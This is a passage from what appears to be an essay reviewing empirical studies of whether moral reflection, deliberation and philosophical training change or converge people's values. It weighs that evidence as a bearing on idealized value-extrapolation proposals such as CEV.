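The first experiment had fewer than 40 people in each condition, so a comparison between any two conditions had a margin of error of about 23 percentage points. The film experiment was much more sensitive, with a 75% chance of detecting even an effect that psychologists conventionally call small. Kneer and colleagues accept that they can't rule out small effects, but argue that these wouldn't be enough to support the reflection defense. In the control group, more than 80% of people said that Kate knew the date and only about 30% that she believed it, although most philosophers hold that nobody can know something without believing it. A small effect of reflection would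 leave most of that gap in place.

This is a good reply to someone who thinks a little more care would bring the public into line with philosophers. It is less useful for idealized extrapolation, where small effects could add up. If each minute of thought moved answers by two percentage points, a gap of 50 points would close in 25 minutes. Nothing in the data suggests this would happen, but an experiment that cannot detect a two-point change cannot rule it out. Few people care whether Wanda knows the time, so stable answers about her are at best indirect evidence about how stable people's values are.

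The best-known experiment on moral questions did find an effect. In *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, Paxton, Ungar and Greene (2012) gave people the Cognitive Reflection Test, three short puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Participants also judged three dilemmas in which someone could save several people by killing one. In one of these, a submarine captain could shoot a dying crewman so that the oxygen lasts for the others. Participants who did the puzzles first found the killings more acceptable than those who judged the dilemmas first.

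Pereira (2024), in *Replication of Experiment 1 by Paxton, Unger, and Greene (2012, Cognitive Science)*, reports that the average rating on a scale from 1 to 7 was 3.77 for people who did the puzzles first and 3.25 for people who did the dilemmas first. The difference of 0.43 standard deviations is a moderate effect and was barely statistically significant. Pereira also describes several attempts to repeat the experiment. In 2019, Fereday found a tiny difference in the opposite direction. In 2017, Attie and Knobe tested about 300 people and found a nonsignificant difference of 0.20 points in the original direction. Paxton and colleagues did find the effect again in 2014 with a different dilemma. FORRT's *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists two attempts and counts both as failures.

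Attie and Knobe's failed replication doesn't rule out the original effect. They found a difference of 0.20 points, with a margin of error of about 0.34 either way, so the true difference could be zero or about as large as the original 0.52. Still, the best guess from all these attempts is a small effect or none.

It is also unclear how solving the puzzles affects people. Baron, Scott and colleagues (2015), in *Why does the Cognitive Reflection Test (sometimes) predict utilitarian moral judgment*, found that puzzles without an obvious wrong answer can predict utilitarian judgments just as well. A high score may therefore reflect something other than a habit of overruling gut reactions, and solving the puzzles may not make people more likely to overrule theirs.

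### Order and wording

Another kind of experiment tests whether reflection protects people from influences they would probably disown. For *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with other graduate degrees. They told a randomly chosen half that they wanted considered responses. These participants had to wait at least 15 seconds before each answer, and were asked to think about arguments on both sides, variants of the case and other ways of describing it. The rest answered without special instructions.

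Everyone rated two versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway vehicle is about to kill five people. In Switch, someone diverts it onto a sidetrack, where it kills one person instead. The other version was either Push, in which someone shoves a hiker with a heavy backpack into the vehicle's path, or Drop, in which someone pulls a lever that drops a person into its path. The scale ran from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad), with 4 as neutral.

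People who saw Switch first rated it 3.2 on average, while people who had already judged Push or Drop rated it 4.2, on the other side of neutral. The order also affected how many people gave two cases the same rating. When Switch came first, 24% rated Switch and Push the same, compared with 45% when Push came first. For Switch and Drop, the figures were 46% when Switch came first and 70% when Drop did.

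The reflection instructions did not detectably shrink these effects. Given the statistical power they report, Schwitzgebel and Cushman had a 95% chance of detecting a difference as large as that between a 32-point order effect without the instructions and a 12-point effect with them. They would probably not have detected a reduction of only a quarter.

Reflection did change people's answers, though. Those who received the instructions judged Push and especially Drop more harshly, and 39% of them gave their two cases the same rating, compared with 54% of the others. The instructions clearly influenced how people judged the cases but left the order effect about the same size, which makes this null result more informative than most.

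The results were similar for wording. In one problem, a disease would kill 800 people. One program would save 200 of them for certain, and the other had a one-in-four chance of saving everyone and otherwise would save nobody. Some participants read the same options described as numbers of deaths. On the first such problem they saw, 79% of philosophers and 83% of non-philosophers chose the gamble when the options described deaths, but only 32% and 43% did when they described lives saved. Asking participants to pause and reflect, and explicitly suggesting that they consider other descriptions, made no detectable difference.

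These findings suggest that people's judgments still depend on how they came to a question, even after a minute's thought. They are weaker evidence of path dependence in the strict sense, because someone who rated Switch first had not yet seen Push. To test whether order still matters once people have seen all the cases, researchers would have to let them revise their answers.

### Average views and the spread of views

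In *Does Momentary Outcome‐Based Reflection Shape Bioethical Views?*, Isern‐Mas, Bystranowski and colleagues (2024) studied seven issues that divide the public, including vaccines, abortion and genetically modified organisms. These issues are closer to most people's lives than trolley problems. The researchers started from the observation that many people with permissive views on bioethics also think that an act's consequences determine whether it is right. If thinking about consequences leads them to those views, it might move other people the same way.

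For each issue, the researchers identified factual questions behind the moral disagreement. They recorded participants' moral views, then a week later asked participants to reflect briefly on the factual questions and recorded their views again. Overall, the reflection changed neither how permissive participants were on average nor how much their views differed.

This experiment bears more directly on CEV than the others that add only moments of thought, because it measured whether people's views on real disputes became more alike. They did not, and the experiment offers some evidence about why. Statistical models that took account of each person's earlier answers indicated that participants were reasoning from consequences. Isern-Mas and colleagues suggest that people have a lot of freedom in how they answer the factual questions. Two people may both reason carefully about the consequences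 of genetically modified crops, one thinking of hunger and the other of damage to wild plants, and end up no closer than before.

Nobody told the participants the answers, so they had to rely on what they already believed. The experiment therefore tests whether people come to agree about the facts by thinking about them for a moment, and unsurprisingly they don't. It doesn't test Boyd's claim that agreement about the facts would end most moral disputes.

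The average and spread of answers can also stay constant while individual answers change a good deal. If one person moves from 3 to 5 on a scale and another moves from 5 to 3, both figures stay the same. Some answers would shift over a week even without reflection. So the result is evidence against a general drift towards permissive views or consensus, but not evidence that nobody changed their mind.

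### What people do with the extra time

A pause may help only people who have something new to think about. In their other experiment, Paxton and colleagues described consensual sex between adult siblings, which most people condemn even after hearing it defended. Participants read either a strong or a weak argument that the siblings had done nothing wrong, and only some had extra time to think about it. The strong argument persuaded people more than the weak one, but only when they had the extra time.

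If reliable, this result would be what supporters of idealization hope for. It would mean that time helps people tell good arguments from bad ones, even when the conclusion disgusts them, and more time might help them further. But the original sample was small. According to Sýkora's *Reflektování a usuzování v morálním rozhodování*, a Czech account of the research, it consisted of 142 people from a Harvard participant pool. That is about 35 people in each of the four conditions.

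Herec, Sýkora and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment twice with Czech students, and published their analysis plans beforehand. Half the students had two minutes to reflect on the argument and half had none. In the first attempt, with 347 students, neither the quality of the argument nor the extra time made any difference. In the second, with 717, the strong argument was slightly more persuasive than the weak one, but its advantage was no larger among students who had time to think. They conclude in *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment: Two Preregistered Replications* that either the original effect doesn't exist or it depends on the setting and the participants.

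The replications weaken the claim that two minutes of thought help people weigh an argument. They are weaker evidence on whether arguments and time together can change moral views, because the strong argument was barely more persuasive than the weak one. If people find both arguments about equally unconvincing, they have little reason to distinguish between them, even with extra time. An argument that persuades some people immediately would provide a better test.

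What people think about may matter more than how long they think. PsyPost's *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* describes research in which participants considered their reasons before judging moral dilemmas. Doing so made their judgments depend more on whether an act would break a moral norm. They sometimes took slightly longer to answer, but the extra time did not consistently explain the effect. The researchers did not control which reasons people considered, so they can't tell whether a particular kind of reasoning was responsible.

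These results don't all point in the same direction. Paxton and colleagues' puzzles were supposed to make people more willing to kill one person to save several. Thinking about reasons made people pay more attention to moral norms, which often forbid such killings. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's instructions made people judge pushing or dropping someone to their death more harshly. Anyone extrapolating from a few minutes of reflection to unlimited reflection would first have to decide which of these activities counts as reflection. The findings don't settle that, and Carlsmith's worry about hidden value judgments in the choice of procedure applies even to a two-minute task.

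### Seeing related cases together

The clearest change in these experiments occurred when people could compare their own answers. *Fallible but improvable* (2026) reports two exploratory studies, with 148 and 451 participants, and a third study, with 1,313, that tested predictions made in advance. Participants used a six-point scale to judge five pairs of cases that the researchers had chosen to be morally equivalent. The researchers measured inconsistency as the sum of the differences between paired answers, which could range from 0 to 25.

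Everyone then judged the cases again. One group saw them on separate screens, one after another, as before. Another group saw both cases of a pair on the same screen. The last group also saw the pairs together, but first looked at their earlier answers and said whether they thought those answers were consistent.

| How people saw the cases the second time | Average inconsistency before | Average inconsistency after | Average reduction per person | Inconsistent pairs that became fully consistent |
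|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separately | 5.11 | 3.68 | 23% | 38% |
| Together | 5.10 | 2.98 | 38% | 52% |
| Together, after a question about consistency | 5.26 | 2.82 | 48% | 51% |

People became more consistent even when they saw the cases separately. If their answers had only varied randomly around a fixed opinion, their average inconsistency would have stayed about the same. Seeing the cases together helped more, by 15 percentage points. That difference is far too large to attribute to chance (p < 0.001), but it is only about a quarter of a standard deviation.

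The effect of asking people about their consistency is harder to judge. The question added a further 10 points to the average reduction, but this fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.069), so it is weak evidence of an effect and doesn't rule one out. The question did not increase the share of inconsistent pairs that people fully resolved. One reason may be that people judge their own consistency poorly. Luptakova, Galizzi and colleagues (2025), in *Do people better recognize inconsistencies in others’ moral judgments than their own?*, found in two British samples, of 814 and 1,623 people, that participants recognized inconsistency more readily in other people's judgments than in their own. In the 2026 experiments, people who openly recognized an inconsistency were more likely to reduce it, but many left it as it was, and many others became more consistent without admitting the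 inconsistency.

Across all three groups, people left 30% of their inconsistent pairs as inconsistent as before and made another 7% more inconsistent. Some may have had a good reason, because the researchers decided which cases were equivalent, and a participant who sees a moral difference between two cases should answer them differently. Others may have changed their answers only because seeing two similar cases on one screen suggested what the researchers wanted. The experiments therefore show that people can become more consistent within minutes, but not that every change was an improvement by their own standards.

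The bigger limitation for CEV is that people can each become consistent without agreeing with one another. Suppose Ann and Ben both rate one case of a pair at 2 and the other at 5. Ann could become consistent by rating both at 2, and Ben by rating both at 5. They would then disagree about both cases, even though they gave identical answers before reflecting.

The wish to be consistent might even produce order effects. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiment, people's ratings of Switch tended to follow their rating of whichever case they had seen first. Someone who has just condemned pushing a man to his death may feel they ought to condemn diverting the boxcar too, but someone who has already approved of diverting it seems to feel less bound to approve of pushing. If so, reflection that made people more consistent could also make their conclusions depend more on which case they considered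 first.

### What a null result can mean

When researchers encourage participants to reflect and their answers stay the same, reflection may have no effect on those answers, participants may have reflected too little to change them, or they may not have reflected any more than usual. A null result supports the first explanation only as far as the researchers can rule out the other two.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman checked whether people took their instructions seriously. For the first trolley case, the median response time was 49 seconds without the instructions and 98 seconds with them. For the second, it rose from 34 to 66 seconds. The compulsory wait accounted for only 15 seconds of each increase, so most participants seem to have chosen to take longer. They may have spent the extra time on something else, but the change in their ratings suggests that at least some of them were thinking about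 the cases. The order effect therefore probably survived some real reflection, though the experiment doesn't show whether it would survive an hour of it.

Kneer and colleagues' null results are more open to doubt. A compulsory delay makes people wait but doesn't guarantee that they think. The researchers recorded response times, but they report no test of whether the promise of payment, the demand for reasons or the puzzle made people take longer or think harder. Participants on the basic rate of 20 cents could earn another 20 cents for a correct answer. Kneer and colleagues reply that psychologists have now tried eight ways of identifying or encouraging reflective judgment, counting earlier research, and that none of them supports the reflection defense. That would be strong evidence if the eight methods had unrelated weaknesses. But in nearly all of them, people answer short questionnaires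 and think for a minute or so, and if that is too little thought, nearly all the methods share the same weakness.

The control group may also have been reflecting already. Kneer and colleagues excluded people who failed checks of attention or comprehension. In the experiment about Kate, they excluded 233 people and kept 385, so those left in the control group were fairly careful readers. If they were already thinking as hard as they could, encouragement would have added nothing. Kneer and colleagues believe this is at most part of the explanation, because many participants answered too quickly to have reflected much.

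Other researchers looked for signs of the reasoning itself. Isern-Mas and colleagues' models indicated that people drew on factual considerations, so it is unlikely that average views stayed the same simply because nobody was thinking. Because the 2026 experiments recorded whether people who received the prompt recognized their own inconsistency, and not only their final answers, they could show that recognition was neither necessary nor sufficient for a change.

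Kneer and colleagues prefer a more radical explanation of their results. They suggest that reflection usually leads people to find reasons for the judgment they have already made, and seldom to change it unless it is mistaken by their own standards, as it often is in studies of arithmetic or financial decisions. This fits much of the other evidence. People revise an answer when they see it next to another answer that contradicts it, and they accept that a ball costs five cents once someone explains the sum. When they only spend longer on a case they already feel confident about, they mostly give the same answer. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's results fit less well, because reflection changed how people rated the trolley cases even though nobody had shown them a mistake.

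If Kneer and colleagues are right, and if the pattern continued however long people thought, reflection would remove contradictions and factual errors but otherwise strengthen whatever view each person started with. Early differences would then last forever, as in process A of the urn model, making convergence less likely. But experiments that add a minute of thought would produce much the same results if people defended their views at first and began to doubt them only after weeks of hearing good objections. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers need participants who have received new information, had to answer people who disagree with them, or studied the questions for years.

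## Studies of information, discussion and long training

Some studies involve much more than a minute of thought. Participants may spend a weekend in briefings and debate, take a class on one moral question, or study philosophy for three years as part of a degree. They come closer to the patient, well-informed person of the modest ideal, and some of these studies run long enough to suggest whether changes of view last.

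### A weekend in Dallas

The political scientist James Fishkin developed Deliberative Polling to find out what the public would think about an issue if people could consider it under good conditions. Organizers survey a random sample of people, give them a briefing with arguments for and against each proposal, and bring them together, usually for a long weekend. Participants talk in small groups with moderators who hide their own views, and they question panels of experts who disagree with one another. At the end they answer the survey again in private, and nobody asks them to reach a joint decision.

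*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes America in One Room, which brought 526 registered American voters to Dallas for a weekend of briefing and discussion in September 2019. Participants rated 47 proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favor) before and after the weekend. A control group of 844 people answered the same questions without the briefing or discussion, and their views hardly changed.

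The researchers focused on 26 proposals that many Democrats initially rated at one end of the scale and many Republicans at the other. The table shows average ratings for five of them.

| Proposal | Democrats | Republicans | Distance between the parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.30 → 2.39 | 7.05 → 4.72 | 3.75 → 2.33 |
| Keep protecting people whose parents brought them to the US illegally as children | 8.74 → 9.25 | 4.64 → 6.11 | 4.10 → 3.14 |
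| Raise the minimum wage to $15 | 8.31 → 6.34 | 3.26 → 2.57 | 5.05 → 3.77 |
| Give every newborn a savings bond | 6.82 → 3.51 | 2.68 → 1.35 | 4.14 → 2.16 |
| Adopt a Green New Deal | 8.08 → 7.94 | 3.49 → 2.96 | 4.59 → 4.98 |

The parties drew closer on 22 of the 26 proposals, sometimes by moving in the same direction. Both became more favorable to immigrants, with Republicans moving further, and both turned against the savings bond, with Democrats moving further. Averaged over all 26 proposals, the distance between the parties fell from about 3.9 points to 3.0.

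People who had started at 0 or 10 also moved toward the middle on every proposal. Some of that would happen by chance, because someone at the end of a scale can move in only one direction. But they moved closer together significantly more than people in the control group who had started at the same extremes, so chance explains only part of the movement.

The researchers chose these 26 proposals because the parties started far apart on them. The parties moved significantly closer on only five of the other 21. The weekend therefore reduced sharp party divisions without bringing the parties closer in general.

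### Large changes and little convergence

The average opinions of two parties can move closer while individuals disagree almost as much as before. Suppose two equally large parties have averages 3.9 points apart, and opinions within each party have a standard deviation of 3 points. If the averages move to 3.0 points apart and nothing else changes, the standard deviation of everyone's opinions falls only from about 3.6 to 3.4.

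Political scientists found a similar pattern when they pooled 21 Deliberative Polls, in which 5,736 people discussed 139 issues in 372 small groups. On a scale from 0 to 1, people's views on an issue moved by an average of 0.20, a large change. The spread of opinion within a group shrank in about 60% of cases, but the standard deviation fell by only 0.013 on average, so the groups ended up nearly as divided as they had begun.

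The researchers who pooled these polls assume that each person has a "full-consideration" attitude, the one they would hold with unlimited information and thought. This is close to the ideal limit for a single policy. The researchers acknowledge that nobody can observe this attitude but argue that deliberation brings people nearer to it. Participants learned about the issues, and their groups showed no strong tendency to conform, to become more extreme, or to adopt the views of members who were male, richer or better educated. This is good evidence against some of the ways discussion might mislead people. It is weaker evidence that participants moved in the right direction, because people who changed their answers haphazardly might also have shown none of these tendencies.

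Some evidence suggests that the changes were not haphazard. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) links changes of opinion after deliberation to participants selectively adopting well-reasoned arguments, which can rearrange opinions in ways that standard measures of polarization miss. The paper also finds that different notions of a good argument are associated with different outcomes. As with shorter exercises, the result may therefore depend on what counts as reflecting well.

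### Ten months later

A follow-up study, *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024), helps show whether these views had settled. It combined each person's answers on the 26 proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). During the weekend, participants had moved to the left on four issues and to the right on the economy. By July 2020, ten months later, they had moved a long way back. Some differences from their original views remained, but these seemed to disappear once the researchers allowed for changes in the control group.

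A later event in the same series, on democratic reform, had a partly lasting effect. Republican support for online voter registration rose from 30% to 48% over the weekend and stood at 38% three months later.

Voting followed a different pattern. In October 2020, participants in the Dallas event favored Joe Biden over Donald Trump by 28 percentage points, while the control group favored Biden by 4. Fishkin and colleagues think this gap arose because the weekend made people more politically engaged. Participants followed the campaign more closely, knew more about politics and were more likely to believe their opinions deserved a hearing. The researchers checked that the two groups remained comparable as people dropped out, but their explanation also assumes that no unmeasured factor affected both engagement and voting, which is hard to verify. If they are right, the weekend affected people's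 habits as citizens for longer than it affected their opinions about policy.

The return to earlier opinions is ambiguous. Participants probably forgot many of the arguments, and an idealized person would not. They also went back to their usual friends and news sources in an election year. On the other hand, their opinions on Sunday afternoon may have been partly due to a friendly atmosphere that could not last. In either case, the opinions surveyed at the end of the weekend had not yet settled.

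The reversal is also a reason not to extrapolate. The distance between the parties fell by about 23%. If every further weekend had the same proportional effect, ten weekends would reduce it from 3.9 points to 0.3. But this assumes that further reflection would keep shrinking the distance, and that the effect of each weekend would last until the next.

### When discussion drives people apart

Many other experiments on discussion have had nearly the opposite result. Sunstein (2000), in *Deliberative Trouble?*, reviews research on group polarization, the tendency of a group's members to become more extreme in the direction they already leaned. For example, people who tentatively favor gun control will probably favor it enthusiastically after discussing it with each other.

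Sunstein describes two main causes. First, people want others in the group to think well of them, and want to think well of themselves, so they adjust their positions to those around them. Second, a group that leans one way has a limited pool of arguments, most of which support that side. This second cause works much like process A in the urn model, where each draw tends to add to whatever is already in the majority.

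Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007), in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, had 63 people in Colorado discuss global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Each group came from either Boulder, a mostly liberal city, or Colorado Springs, a mostly conservative one. The liberals became more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives more conservative, even when they gave their opinions anonymously. Opinions within each group became more alike, while the two cities moved further apart. An experiment run only in Boulder would have suggested that discussion makes people converge.

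The Dallas and Colorado events differed in several ways at once:

- Participants in Dallas met people from the other party, while those in Colorado met people who mostly agreed with them.
- In Dallas, the briefing and the experts supplied arguments that a group might not have thought of.
- Moderators in Dallas made sure that groups discussed the arguments on both sides.
- The Colorado groups tried to agree on a verdict, which encourages people to give way to the majority. In Dallas there was no vote or show of hands.

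Sunstein himself attributes the absence of systematic polarization in Fishkin's groups to their unusual setting, especially the materials. A Finnish experiment by Kim Strandberg, Staffan Himmelroos and Kimmo Grönlund (2019) isolated some of these features. Like-minded groups became more extreme when they talked freely, but not when they had a facilitator and discussion rules. This suggests that the format of a discussion matters as well as the mix of people in it.

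This complicates Yudkowsky's condition that people should have "grown up farther together". People who grew up together in Boulder might end up with different values than people who grew up together in a perfectly mixed society. An idealizer can reasonably prefer balanced discussion, since people who have heard only one side are missing relevant arguments. But other choices are harder to justify. Lindell, in a chapter on citizen deliberation, observes that researchers normally consider moderation desirable and are often suspicious of polarization. If organizers chose their rules because those rules produce moderate opinions, the moderate opinions would be poor evidence about where reflection leads.

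### Thinking alone and thinking together

Deliberative Polls also bear on whether people reflect better with others than alone. Fishkin and colleagues report that, in polls that tested the effect of information separately, people who received information without discussion showed little or no change of opinion. This is some evidence against the hope that facts alone would end most moral disputes, though participants may not have absorbed the information they were given.

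*On The Epistemic Value of Reflection* (Ambardekar, 2024) defends social reflection against the philosopher Hilary Kornblith, who argues that psychology has shown reflection to be unreliable. One of Kornblith's reasons is that people are often wrong about why they believe something. In one experiment, people judging stockings chose those at the right end of the display about four times as often as those at the left, then said they had chosen them for the knit or the workmanship. Kornblith's other reason is that reflection seldom changes people's minds for the better.

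Ambardekar answers the first point by noting that people can assess a reason without knowing whether it is the cause of their belief. A juror, for example, can ask whether the evidence supports a guilty verdict without considering her own psychology. He answers the second by arguing that Kornblith's evidence concerns people reflecting alone, so it does not show that reflection also fails when others challenge their reasons. He calls this a ground for optimism but does not claim to have shown that reflection is reliable overall.

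His optimism gets some support from the finding that people notice inconsistencies more readily in other people's moral judgments than in their own. A discussion partner could point out contradictions that a person thinking alone would miss. But the people in Boulder also reflected together, and they mostly reinforced each other's views. The advantage seems to depend on having a partner who disagrees.

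Applying Ambardekar's argument to values raises another problem. He and Kornblith judge reflection by whether it leads to the truth, as when several people work through a logic quiz together and check each other's steps. An idealizing subjectivist can't check a group's values this way, and so needs another reason to call a change an improvement, such as that people still endorse it after they leave the group. The Dallas follow-up gives reason to doubt that they do.

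### A class on eating meat

Participants who consider 47 proposals in a weekend have little time for each one. Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer studied a single moral question in *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (2020). They assigned 1,143 students in four large philosophy classes to study either the ethics of eating meat or, as a control, the ethics of giving to charity. Students read a philosophical article, could watch a related video, and then discussed the topic for 50 minutes.

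In a later questionnaire, 43% of the students who had studied meat agreed that eating the meat of factory-farmed animals is unethical, compared with 29% of the others. The researchers also obtained 13,642 receipts from campus restaurants for 495 of the students. In both groups, 52% of purchases above about five dollars contained meat before the classes. Afterwards, this fell to 45% among students who had studied meat and stayed at 52% among the rest.

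This is some of the best evidence that moral reflection can change people, because the students did not choose their topic and the receipts record what they bought. However, the study covers only a short period after the class. In a randomized trial by Andrew Jalil, Joshua Tasoff and Arturo Vargas Bustamante, students who heard a talk about the effects of meat on the climate and on health ate about 5.6 percentage points less meat than a control group, and the difference showed no sign of fading over three years. The talk mainly gave them facts, so the trial is better evidence about information than about moral argument. It does show that the effects of one session can outlast those of the weekend in Dallas, perhaps because people who change their lunch order form a new habit.

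The ethics class changed opinions without making them more alike. Two students picked at random will disagree about a view 41% of the time if 29% of students hold it, and 49% of the time if 43% do. Had the class persuaded another 40% of the students, disagreement would have fallen to 28%. So if an argument eventually convinces nearly everyone of a minority view, disagreement first rises and then falls, and a researcher who stopped early would mistake the start of convergence for divergence.

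The students who studied the ethics of eating meat read an article in favor of vegetarianism. No group read an equally strong defense of eating meat, so the experiment can't show whether students who read that defense first would have ended up with the same view.

### Three years of philosophy

Philosophy students spend years on arguments of this kind. Philosophers' judgments about famous cases often differ from other people's, and there are at least three possible explanations. Training may make people better at judging cases, unusual people may choose to study philosophy, or students who disagree with the textbooks may leave the field.

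Researchers followed 226 undergraduates from two intakes at the University of Warsaw. Some studied philosophy, and others studied cognitive science and served as a control group. The students judged the same ten cases up to seven times, at the start of each of six semesters and once more after the scheduled end of the degree. The researchers combined each answer and the student's confidence in it into a score from −5 to 5.

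Most of the cases were not moral, and the largest changes were in cases about knowledge. In one, a driver sees a real barn in an area full of convincing fakes. At first, philosophy students tended to say that he knows it is a barn. After one semester they tended to say that he doesn't, which is the standard view among philosophers. They also became much more likely to deny knowledge in a case like Gettier's. Their epistemology course had covered both cases, and the control group did not change in the same way. The philosophy students' answers changed much less on another case about knowledge, which the course did not cover.

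The researchers classed three cases as ethics or moral philosophy:

- In Judith Jarvis Thomson's violinist case, someone's body is keeping a famous violinist alive, and the question is whether that person has a duty to stay connected. During the ethics course, philosophy students moved about one point towards saying yes, which is the opposite of Thomson's view. A semester later they had moved back.
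- In Robert Nozick's experience machine, people choose between real life and a machine that would give them any experiences they liked. Students in both groups preferred real life, and the main analysis found no significant change.
- In Harry Frankfurt's case, a man commits a murder that he could not have avoided. Students in both groups confidently blamed him from the beginning, and later changes were small.

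Of these, only the violinist case is directly about what someone ought to do, so the study provides little evidence about moral values. That evidence looks more like stability, with one temporary disturbance, than steady movement towards a shared view.

Selection explained little. At the start, philosophy students differed considerably from the control group on only two of the ten cases, and neither was one of the three ethics cases. About half of the students were missing by the third survey, but their first answers did not differ significantly from those of the students who remained. The main results were also much the same among students who completed at least six of the seven surveys. The researchers could not check whether selection has more effect later, when a few graduates become professional philosophers.

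Training mostly affected students' judgments about cases that their teachers had discussed. The researchers therefore think it more likely that students adopted the standard answers they were taught than that they acquired a general skill of judging cases. The students were not randomly assigned to their degrees, and those in the control group also took some philosophy, which may have hidden part of the effect. Still, if the researchers are right, philosophers may agree about a famous case only because they attended similar courses.

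### A lifetime of philosophy

Professional moral philosophers have probably thought longer and harder about what matters than anyone else researchers can survey, but they still disagree. When David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed almost 1,800 philosophers in 2020, 32% favored deontology (which emphasizes duties), 31% consequentialism (which judges acts by their results), and 37% virtue ethics (which emphasizes character). About 48% thought it permissible to eat meat in ordinary circumstances, while 45% favored vegetarianism or veganism.

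Someone could use this as evidence against convergence at the ideal limit:

1. If reflection made people's values converge, those who had reflected most would largely agree.
2. Moral philosophers have reflected most.
3. Moral philosophers do not largely agree.
4. So reflection probably does not make people's values converge.

Studies of philosophers cover more years of careful reflection than any other evidence, and philosophers spend much of that time answering intelligent people who disagree with them. But there are several objections to relying on these studies.

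Philosophy may attract people who enjoy arguing or who hold unusual views. The Warsaw study found little sign of this among undergraduates, though it hardly tested moral views. Philosophers also have professional reasons to disagree. Journals are more likely to publish a new objection than a paper endorsing a common view, and a philosopher who has defended a theory for thirty years has a lot to lose by giving it up. These incentives probably exaggerate disagreement in print. They should affect survey answers less, though people who have defended a position for decades may sincerely believe it.

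Shared training has the opposite effect. Philosophers read many of the same books and, if the Warsaw researchers are right, learn many of the same answers. This should make them agree more than independent thinkers would, so their remaining disagreement is stronger evidence.

People can also disagree about theory and agree about what to do. Derek Parfit argued that the best versions of several rival moral theories coincide, as if their defenders were climbing the same mountain from different sides. If he were right, disagreement about theory would matter less for CEV. But the nearly even division over eating meat suggests that people still disagree about what to do.

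Finally, a philosopher's career is short: forty years at 2,000 hours a year is 80,000 hours. Carlsmith's ten copies, thinking for a thousand years each, would have about 88 million hours, or 1,100 times as many. Philosophers also have ordinary memories, and the order in which they meet cases still affects their judgments. Their disagreement is therefore fairly strong evidence that a few decades of human reflection do not produce agreement on contested moral questions. That result is significant if the ideal self is a patient human being, but it provides little evidence about galaxy Joe, because the first premise does not specify how much reflection convergence would need.

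### Two amounts of reflection or a trend

Researchers could say more about the limit if they knew how people's views change as the amount of reflection increases. Most of these studies compare only two amounts. The Dallas participants had one weekend of deliberation and the control group had none. The follow-up measured the participants' policy views a third time without further deliberation, so it shows what happens after organized reflection stops. The experiment on eating meat likewise compared one class with none, and the survey of philosophers had no comparison group with less training.

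Unlike the others, the Warsaw study measured the same people repeatedly while their training continued. It found sudden changes when a course covered a case, and little change otherwise. A curve fitted to such data would mostly reflect when the courses covered each case. If a student's next large change depends on which argument a teacher presents next, data from the previous six semesters won't predict it well.

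The studies cannot be combined to show how the effects of reflection depend on its length, because they involved different people answering different questions after different kinds of reflection. A minute of thought changed little, a weekend narrowed party divisions by a quarter, and a career left wide disagreement, but those other differences could explain some or all of the contrast.

Lindell cites studies suggesting that participants who know less change their opinions more during deliberation. This may be a sign that opinions settle as people learn more, since we would expect it if each new fact or argument mattered less to someone who had already heard many. But people who know a lot about politics may also be better at finding reasons to dismiss what they hear, and then their views would be stable even if they had not considered the best arguments against them.

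## Which findings may be artifacts and which may last

People whose opinions stay the same through a weekend of discussion may have good reasons for them, or they may be skilled at dismissing objections. Survey results would look the same either way, but idealization would probably remove the second cause. A finding that depends on a human limitation in this way is an artifact of that limitation and would not appear in fully idealized reflection.

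### Three steps for finding artifacts

A researcher who suspects that a finding is an artifact can take three steps:

1. Identify the mechanism that produces the finding.
2. Ask whether idealization would remove that mechanism.
3. Weaken the mechanism in actual people and see whether the finding weakens too.

Fred's choice of box A is an easy case. Full information would correct his false belief about the diamond, and if someone tells him the truth today, he chooses box B.

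The third step guards against a wrong guess in the first. Suppose a researcher thinks ignorance explains why two groups are 40 points apart on a policy. She gives them a briefing that corrects half their factual errors. If the gap falls to 20 points, ignorance may explain all of it. If it falls only to 35, correcting the remaining errors might bring it to 30, and something else must explain the rest. This assumes that each error matters equally, which may be false.

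The second step depends on how much the ideal self differs from the actual one. A patient, well-informed human has no deadline but still forgets things, so an effect of forgetting might persist under a modest idealization and disappear under a more drastic one.

### People who disagree with themselves

People sometimes seem to change their views for no reason. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) asked 288 people, nearly all of them British, about six dilemmas in which a character could sacrifice one person to save five others. Participants rated on a seven-point scale whether the character should make the sacrifice, then rated the same dilemmas again six to eight days later, with the characters renamed.

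On average, 49% of participants changed their rating of a given dilemma, typically by about two points. In 14% of cases they crossed the midpoint, for instance from thinking the person should act to thinking they shouldn't. More than half of participants reversed at least one of their six judgments. The correlation between the first and second ratings was 0.66.

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong analyzed a third round of ratings from 241 of the participants to find out whether people had changed their minds for reasons. They assumed that a change based on a good reason would usually last, but people who had changed a rating once were more likely to change it again. This is weak evidence that small changes lacked good reasons, because someone who is gradually changing their mind would also change twice. The evidence is stronger for reversals, since a second reversal returns a person to the side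 they started on. The odds of a reversal were about five times as high for people who had already reversed. Only about a sixth of the changes came from people who said they had changed their mind after thinking about a dilemma or discussing it.

Instability seems to be concentrated in hard cases. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants answered in up to ten sessions over two weeks and saw some pairs of patients repeatedly. In the larger of two experiments, the 82 participants departed from their usual answer at most 1% of the time on pairs that nearly everyone agreed about, compared with 12% to 14% of the time on pairs that divided people. Accidental choices explain little of this, because participants were asked to confirm each choice and went back in fewer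 than 2% of cases.

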